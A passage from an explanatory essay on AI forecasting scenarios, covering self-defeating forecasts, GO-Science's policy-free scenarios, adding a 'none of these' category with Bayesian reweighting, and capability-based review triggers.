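A forecaster who publishes 40% lowers the true risk to 20% and will look too pessimistic. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 27%, because the risk that results from publishing it is also about 27%. But publishing 27% leaves a higher risk than publishing 40% does, so the most accurate forecast isn't the most useful warning. These numbers are invented and assume that people respond to forecasts in a known way, which AI forecasters can't count on.

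GO-Science avoided part of this problem by leaving out all new UK government policy, so that officials can test a policy against a future that doesn't already contain it. But GO-Science also says it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If officials use the scenarios well, the outcome should differ from all of them in the areas that policy can affect, and anyone grading the scenarios shouldn't treat that difference as an error.

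Pauses in training also make forecasts hard to test. If a company holds back a model because of warnings about its abilities, forecasts of what the model would do after public release can't be tested. A grader can still check whether the scenario set included a future in which developers held models back.

### Repairing a set

The simplest fix is to add a category for everything the scenarios don't describe. FRI could have offered its panel "none of these", or separate options for less progress than "slow" and more than "rapid". Such a category is hard to plan for because it describes no specific future, but the probability experts give it is useful to know, since a high figure such as 30% would mean the set needs another scenario.

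A residual also keeps the weights from getting stuck. When new data arrive, an analyst can update each scenario's weight w by how probable the data were under it, written L:

$$w_j' = \frac{w_j L_j}{\sum_k w_k L_k}$$

In the following invented example, a year of fast progress arrives.

| Scenario | Old weight | Probability of the data | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 0.5 | 53% |
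| Rapid | 20% | 0.6 | 28% |
| None of these | 10% | 0.3 | 7% |

The slow scenario loses half its weight but stays in the set, and it can regain weight if progress stalls. Filtering it out would set its weight to zero, and no later evidence could raise it, because zero times any probability is zero. The column of probabilities is the weak point, because somebody has to judge how likely the data were under each scenario. That is especially hard for "none of these", and a vague scenario will seem to fit almost anything.

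Authors can also say in advance what would make them review the set. GO-Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, so the scenarios were more than a year old when the public first saw them. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. They suggest planners rethink long timelines once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

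They warn against triggers that force a fixed response, because it is hard to foresee what crossing a threshold will mean. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger that only requires a review avoids this problem, but planners still need to define it precisely. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach two-week tasks at 50% success around the end of 2026, based on GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one work week. It would reach them at 80% success in autumn 2027, based on Claude Mythos's horizon of 3.1 hours. Unless planners specify a success rate, they could argue for most of a year about whether the review is due.
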